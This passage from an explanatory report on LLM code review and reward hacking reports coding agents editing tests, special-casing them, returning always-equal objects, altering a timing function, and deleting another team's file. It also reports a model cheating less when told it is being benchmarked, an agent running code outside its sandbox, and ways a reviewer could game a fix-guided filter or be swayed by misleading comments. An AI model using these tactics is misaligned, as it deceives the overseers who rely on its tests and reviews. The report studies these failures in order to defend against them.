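A last experiment measured how true and false complaints in a review affect a coding agent. The agent resolved 61% of 121 issues without a review, 53% with a false review and 93% with an accurate one. The 93% shows how much an accurate review can help, but it doesn't measure how often CIVER would supply one.

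### Questioning an explanation with altered programs

Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, also use edited programs, but to test whether a model's explanation is consistent. Their method, MetaReJ, examines the explanations that LLM repair systems give for their patches, somewhat like an oral exam:

1. MetaReJ makes variants of the buggy program. *Equivalent* variants behave the same way and so have the same bug, while *non-equivalent* ones behave differently. It runs the available tests to confirm this. An equivalent variant must fail the same tests as the original, and a non-equivalent one must fail different tests.
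2. It gives the LLM each variant together with the original patch and asks for an explanation of how to fix the variant.
3. It asks the same LLM whether each new explanation applies to the original program. The answer should be yes for the equivalent variants and no for the others.
4. It counts the wrong answers, with "not sure" as half a wrong answer. If more than half of the answers are wrong, it flags the original explanation as incorrect.

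By default, there are five variants of each kind. If the LLM answers no for three of the equivalent variants, answers yes for two of the others, and is unsure about one more, the score is 5.5 out of 10 and MetaReJ flags the explanation.

One of the bugs is in a Java library for reading JSON data, where a method returns stored text without checking that it exists. One repair system's explanation was that returning this text was itself the mistake. Its patch was wrong but passed every available test. That system's answers to MetaReJ's questions broke both rules, and MetaReJ flagged the explanation. A second system correctly identified the missing check, and its answers were consistent.

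Nguyen Tung and colleagues had people label 1,756 explanations from three repair systems, and 69.3% were incorrect. That error rate is far higher than the rate for explanations of correct rejections in Farrag's and Mahmud's studies, but the repair systems used the older models CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o, and many of the bugs came from real projects. On average, 92% of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged were incorrect, and it flagged 64% of the incorrect ones.

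The 92% is high largely because most of the explanations were incorrect, so flagging at random would have been right 69% of the time. MetaReJ would produce more false alarms with a better model. For ReInFix, the most accurate repair system, it caught 50% of the incorrect explanations and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct ones. At those rates, if only 10 in 100 explanations were incorrect, MetaReJ would flag 5 incorrect explanations and about 8 correct ones.

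As in CIVER, both kinds of edit are necessary. Nguyen Tung and colleagues measured this with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. For ReInFix, the coefficient was 0.43 with both kinds of variant, 0.20 with only the equivalent ones and 0.18 with only the non-equivalent ones.

For most of the incorrect explanations that MetaReJ missed, the LLM defended its wrong reasoning consistently. MetaReJ looks for contradictions, so it can't detect when a model misreads a program the same way every time.

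### When nobody can run the code

A learned score is most attractive for a pull request to a large project that nobody has managed to build, or for a complaint that no test can settle. CIVER can score such complaints without running anything. MetaReJ can't replace execution, because it needs tests to confirm its variants. It also starts from a program known to fail, but a reviewer may answer NO for a correct program, which has no failing tests to compare.

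A model can also predict the test results. *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (2025) describes critics that take a patch and one test at a time and predict whether the patch helps that test pass. The method combines these predictions into an overall verdict. It needs tests but no working environment. However, if each prediction is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, ten predictions for a patch will all be right only about 60% of the time.

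Models also make mistakes about which code runs. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* tested three LLMs on 832 Java bugs and found that the models often mispredicted which lines a test would execute when the code had branches. They also often misidentified the test that triggered the bug.

A score can be wrong in cases that a single run would settle. For example, a repair for the first section's baseless complaint, that `before` could crash when `x` is missing, might add an exception handler. The edit matches the complaint, so a model that compares text may well lower its score after the repair and treat the complaint as valid. But the original code correctly returns `None` when run on a list without `x`.

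A run also gives a developer an input to debug with, whereas a score of 0.8 is only a reason to look. If the code can be run, a team could use the scores to decide which complaints to reproduce first. At an AUROC of 0.60, though, a valid complaint would rank above an invalid one only three times in five.

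## How a check can be gamed

A weak test suite passes some wrong programs by accident, and it passes more when someone is trying to get past it. Suppose a suite catches 95% of wrong programs. A single wrong program has a 5% chance of passing, but an author who tries 20 wrong versions has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.95^20), if the versions pass or fail independently. So a miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to code that a person or a program has selected for passing.

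Program repair tools had this problem before LLMs could write code. They search through many edits and favor any that pass the tests, so they tend to find patches that pass only because the tests miss something, like the patch that stopped a crash by drawing no chart. Researchers say that such a patch *overfits* its tests.

Developers put LLMs under similar pressure when they use reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing a test suite. Earning the reward without doing the task is called *reward hacking*.

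### Authors who fit the tests or change them

Suppose the visible tests for `is_leap` require `False` for 2023 and `True` for 2024 and 2000. This function passes all three:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y in (2000, 2024)
```

Code like this *special-cases* its tests, and a test for any other leap year would expose it. If the author can edit the test files, it is even simpler to change what the tests expect.

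Special-casing is rarely this obvious in a large project, so it is hard to count. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by using tests that an agent cannot pass honestly. It takes 103 hard algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with tests that Claude Sonnet 4 altered to contradict the requirement. In the *one-off* version, one expected value is wrong, as if the leap-year tests required `False` for 2000. In the *conflicting* version, one test would require `False` for 2000 while another still required `True`. The prompt told the agents to follow the requirement, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

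GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for them, objects that compare as equal to whatever a test expects, and code that returns different results for the same call.

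Some of these passes may have been honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that issues in real projects often leave the right behavior unspecified, so a model may take a test as evidence of what the developers want. That would help explain why GPT-5 passed more one-off tasks than conflicting ones, since a single wrong value is easier to mistake for a real requirement than two tests that contradict each other. But it doesn't justify editing a test when the instructions forbid it.

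The rates also come from tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating. An agent that can solve its task has less reason to cheat, so the 76% does not measure the share of GPT-5's ordinary patches that were fraudulent.

Newer models still do this, at rates that vary by model and prompt. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card (the developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt warned against it. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0%, or 37.5% with the warning.

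Gray Swan, a safety company, opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat at an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Some scenarios don't involve tests. In one, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using.

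Gemini 3.8 Flash is also the model that caught every bug in Mahmud's hardware benchmark, so a model with a good record as a reviewer isn't necessarily a trustworthy author.

A model that rarely cheats on a benchmark may cheat more often elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it gives teams a reason to measure cheating on tasks that resemble their own work.

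It isn't settled whether models cheat more on hard tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier models on unseen problems in an environment that had no answer to leak. Nearly every model still searched for one, in the project's history or elsewhere on the machine, mostly on the hardest problems. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. The two studies counted different things. Gui counted attempts to cheat on problems that a model could also solve honestly, and a model that can easily solve a problem doesn't need to look for the answer. Zhong and colleagues counted successful cheats, which can require some understanding of the code.

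### Keeping the tests out of the author's reach

The easiest defense is a stricter prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. But o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strict prompt, and on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. A warning can also increase hacking. *Reward Hacking* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 24.0% of a set of impossible computer-use tasks without a warning and 31.6% with one.

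Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person helped more. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on the ordinary tasks. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1, and it requires someone to answer the flags.

Test files that the author can't change stop the Claude models' most common trick without reducing honest performance, but they don't stop special-casing. They also prevent the author from correcting an old test when a changed requirement makes it wrong, so a team needs a separate way to update tests, ideally with a different person approving the update.

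In the same study, holding out the tests so that the agents never saw them cut cheating to nearly zero. The agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. A compromise is to show some tests and hold out others, but every reported failure reveals a little about the hidden ones. On SWE-bench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average share of ordinary tasks solved from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

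Hidden tests would matter far more against an author who wrote code to fit the visible examples than they did in Farrag's experiment, where nobody had done so. When the fix-guided filter checked rejections against only the examples printed in the requirement, instead of the benchmark's full tests, one of 195 decisions on supposedly correct programs changed. This is weak evidence that a team can skip hidden tests, especially since only HumanEval offered a real comparison. The two sets of tests were identical for MBPP, and most QuixBugs tasks had no hidden tests.

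Hidden tests also have to be somewhere the author can't search, as Gui's result shows. This is one reason to run submitted code in isolation, and another is that code running in the same process as its tests can interfere with them. Zhong and colleagues cite a report by the evaluator METR that o3 altered a timing function to get a false result from a scoring program. A safer harness runs the submitted program in a sandbox, sends it inputs, and takes back plain values, which a separate program compares with the expected ones. This prevents a submission from passing by returning an object built to equal anything.

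Isolation makes tests slower and can introduce errors, like the malformed graphs and false timeouts in Farrag's replication. It also protects the check only if the agent can't run code outside the sandbox. When the sandbox blocked Python during Farrag's Codex reviews, the agent's automatic approval setting let the code run outside it. Codex wasn't trying to cheat, but the same setting would help a cheating agent get around the sandbox.

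Another model can read the agent's work and look for cheating. On LiveCodeBench, Claude monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. A monitor is useful as an extra safeguard, but it requires trusting a model's reading, which running the code was supposed to avoid.

### What the filter's rules reward in a reviewer

A reviewer can also game a check. No study seems to have trained a reviewer on the fix-guided filter's decisions, so this part analyzes the filter's rules. An ordinary model answering a single request isn't rewarded for getting its verdict past the filter. Gaming becomes a risk if a team uses the filter's decisions to train its reviewer or to choose between reviewers.

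Take a buggy program that happens to pass the tests. The reviewer's options are these:

| Reviewer's answer | What the filter does | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| YES | Nothing | YES |
| NO without a fix | Nothing | NO |
| NO with an empty or broken fix | Reverses the verdict | YES |
| NO with a fix that changes nothing on the inputs | Reverses the verdict | YES |
| NO with a fix that passes the tests but changes other outputs | Keeps the verdict | NO |

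The filter never checks a YES verdict, so it treats a YES the same way whether or not the program is correct. A reviewer that is rewarded whenever its verdict survives the filter therefore does best by always answering YES.

Choosing a reviewer by the same measure goes wrong in the same way, because it favors a reviewer that approves everything over an honest one. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs are buggy. At Farrag's adjudicated rates, an honest reviewer wrongly rejects about 5.3 of the correct programs. The filter reversed 30 of 58 such rejections in the replication, so it would overturn nearly three of this reviewer's verdicts. It would overturn none from a reviewer that approves all 100 programs, including the 10 buggy ones.

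The obvious remedy is to score reviewers on whether their verdicts are right, using programs that someone has labeled correct or incorrect by another method. The labeling takes work, and the labels can be wrong.

A NO verdict without a fix also avoids the check. The pipeline can treat it as an incomplete answer and ask again, which requires another request. The reviewer may then invent a poor fix for a real fault, and the filter could reject the correct verdict because of that fix.

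A reviewer that wanted a faulty program approved could answer NO and attach a fix that doesn't run, leading the filter to reverse the verdict. The record would then show that the reviewer rejected the program and the filter wrongly approved it. The defense is to treat a failed fix as undecided instead of as a reason to reverse. Farrag found that, with the tests working, the filter lowered false rejection on the audited Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6% with both reversal rules on, and to 10.0% without the rule for failed fixes. A person would have to review the difference, which is 23 rejections in 1,555 verdicts on supposedly correct programs, or about 1.5%.

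That seems a small drawback. It would probably have been larger with the older models, because the filter had more to correct. In Jin and Chen's study, the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP.

A reviewer can use the last row of the table to protect a baseless NO. If its proposed fix passes the tests but behaves differently from the original code on some unusual input, the rejection stands, whether or not the difference matters. Most of the rejections that ended in this row in Farrag's replication were justified, but those reviewers had no incentive to propose needless changes. A pipeline can ask the reviewer to name the clause of the requirement that supports the new output, and a person can check that clause, though checking many such cases takes a lot of time.

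The released MBPP tests accidentally never execute, which gives some idea of what would happen if somebody disabled the tests. When Farrag ran the filter with the tests as released, it changed 8 correct rejections of buggy MBPP programs to acceptances, compared with none when the tests were switched on. Without the tests, the generated inputs evidently caught many of the bugs, but not all.

Those inputs can be gamed too. Jin and Chen store them for reuse, which makes results easier to reproduce. But a reviewer or author who keeps meeting the same inputs, through training or repeated submissions, can learn to satisfy only those inputs. Generating fresh inputs for each review prevents this, but it requires another model request each time, and the same program may pass one review and fail the next. Saving each set after the decision at least lets someone replay a disputed result.

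The input generator should also come from a different model family than the reviewer, so that the two are less likely to overlook the same cases. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o in both roles for part of their study, and Farrag did the same with GPT-6 Luna. When judging explanations, however, Farrag gave DeepSeek's reviews to a judge from another company. Using a second family means that another supplier will see the team's requirements, and the benefit for this filter has not been measured.

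### Running a sample of the approvals

None of these changes affects a YES verdict. To make approving risky, a team has to run a random sample of the programs the reviewer approved, so that the reviewer can't predict which ones.

Suppose that a share *b* of submitted programs is buggy, that the team tests a share *s* of the YES verdicts, and that a test exposes a buggy program with probability *d*. A reviewer that always approves then gives *n* YES verdicts on *n* programs, and the chance of catching at least one wrong approval is

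1 − (1 − *s* × *b* × *d*)^*n*.

With 10% of programs buggy and tests that expose half of the bugs, the chances are:

| Share of YES verdicts tested | Chance within 100 programs | Chance within 500 programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 5% | 22% | 71% |
| 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 20% | 63% | 99% |

Testing 10% of 500 programs takes about 50 test runs and will usually expose a wrong approval by a cheating reviewer, but careful reviewers make wrong approvals too. Under the same conditions, a reviewer that misses 0.8% of bugs, as in Farrag's benchmark, would have a 2% chance of having one exposed. If the bugs were subtle and an honest reviewer missed 40% of them, the chance would be 63%. In that case, one wrong approval is little evidence of cheating, and the team would need a larger sample to compare rates.

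If the reviewer's reward depends on a tested sample of its approvals, the penalty for a wrong YES has to be larger the less often one is caught. If 10% of approvals are tested and the tests expose half of the bugs, a wrong approval has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught. To have the same effect on average, the penalty must be 20 times as large as it would be if every wrong approval were caught.

A reviewer that approves everything is easy to catch without running any code, because it never answers NO. Sampling is meant to catch a reviewer that rejects an occasional obvious bug and approves everything else. A team can also plant programs it knows are faulty among those under review. Real bugs from the team's own history would be better for this than artificial ones, which Mahmud's reviewers found easier to spot, and someone has to make sure the planted programs never ship.

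### Comments and names that sway the verdict

Whoever writes the code can also influence the reviewer directly, because the reviewer reads everything in the file. Moon and colleagues measured this with contest solutions in five programming languages, 200 correct and 200 incorrect in each. They removed all the comments, then made changes that don't affect a program's behavior, such as adding a one-line comment, scrambling the variable names or inserting a function that nothing calls.

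A comment declaring the code correct made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more lenient on Python. Its false-acceptance rate rose from 19.3% to 34.7%, and its false-rejection rate fell from 35.8% to 17.2%. Its overall accuracy rose slightly, from about 72% to 74%, because it had been rejecting too much correct code. A team that relies on the reviewer to stop bad code is still at risk, because someone can choose to add the comment to bad code.

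Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, raising GPT-4o's false-rejection rate on Java from 13.5% to 40.2%. A stale comment could do this by accident. Claims that an expert had written the code moved accuracy by at most 4.5 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, although Moon and colleagues list such claims among the strong influences.

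The models are old, but *CodeJudgeBench* found the same weakness in a wider test. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of three LLM judges, also tests text that comes with the code, including a confident rationale with a subtle logical flaw. Coding agents routinely attach rationales to their patches, and some of these rationales misled the monitors in ImpossibleBench. In one task, an agent had to stop Django from using two outdated option names. The altered test required the value stored under one of the old names, and the agent changed the code to pass it, citing backward compatibility. The monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted this justification, although the change contradicted the task.

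Moon and colleagues found that asking the judge to write test cases before deciding didn't remove the bias. Running tests would avoid it, because comments don't affect what a program returns. However, the filter gives only partial protection because it checks only rejections. It may reverse a false rejection caused by a misleading comment, but if a comment changes the verdict from NO to YES, only a check on approvals can catch the error.

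A team can strip the comments and the author's explanation before the review. That also removes useful information, such as the unit of a number or the reason for an odd-looking line, and it leaves any misleading variable names in place. The team can instead review the code with and without the comments and run tests whenever the verdicts differ, but this doubles the number of reviews. The model that generates test inputs needs neither precaution if the team gives it the requirement and not the code.
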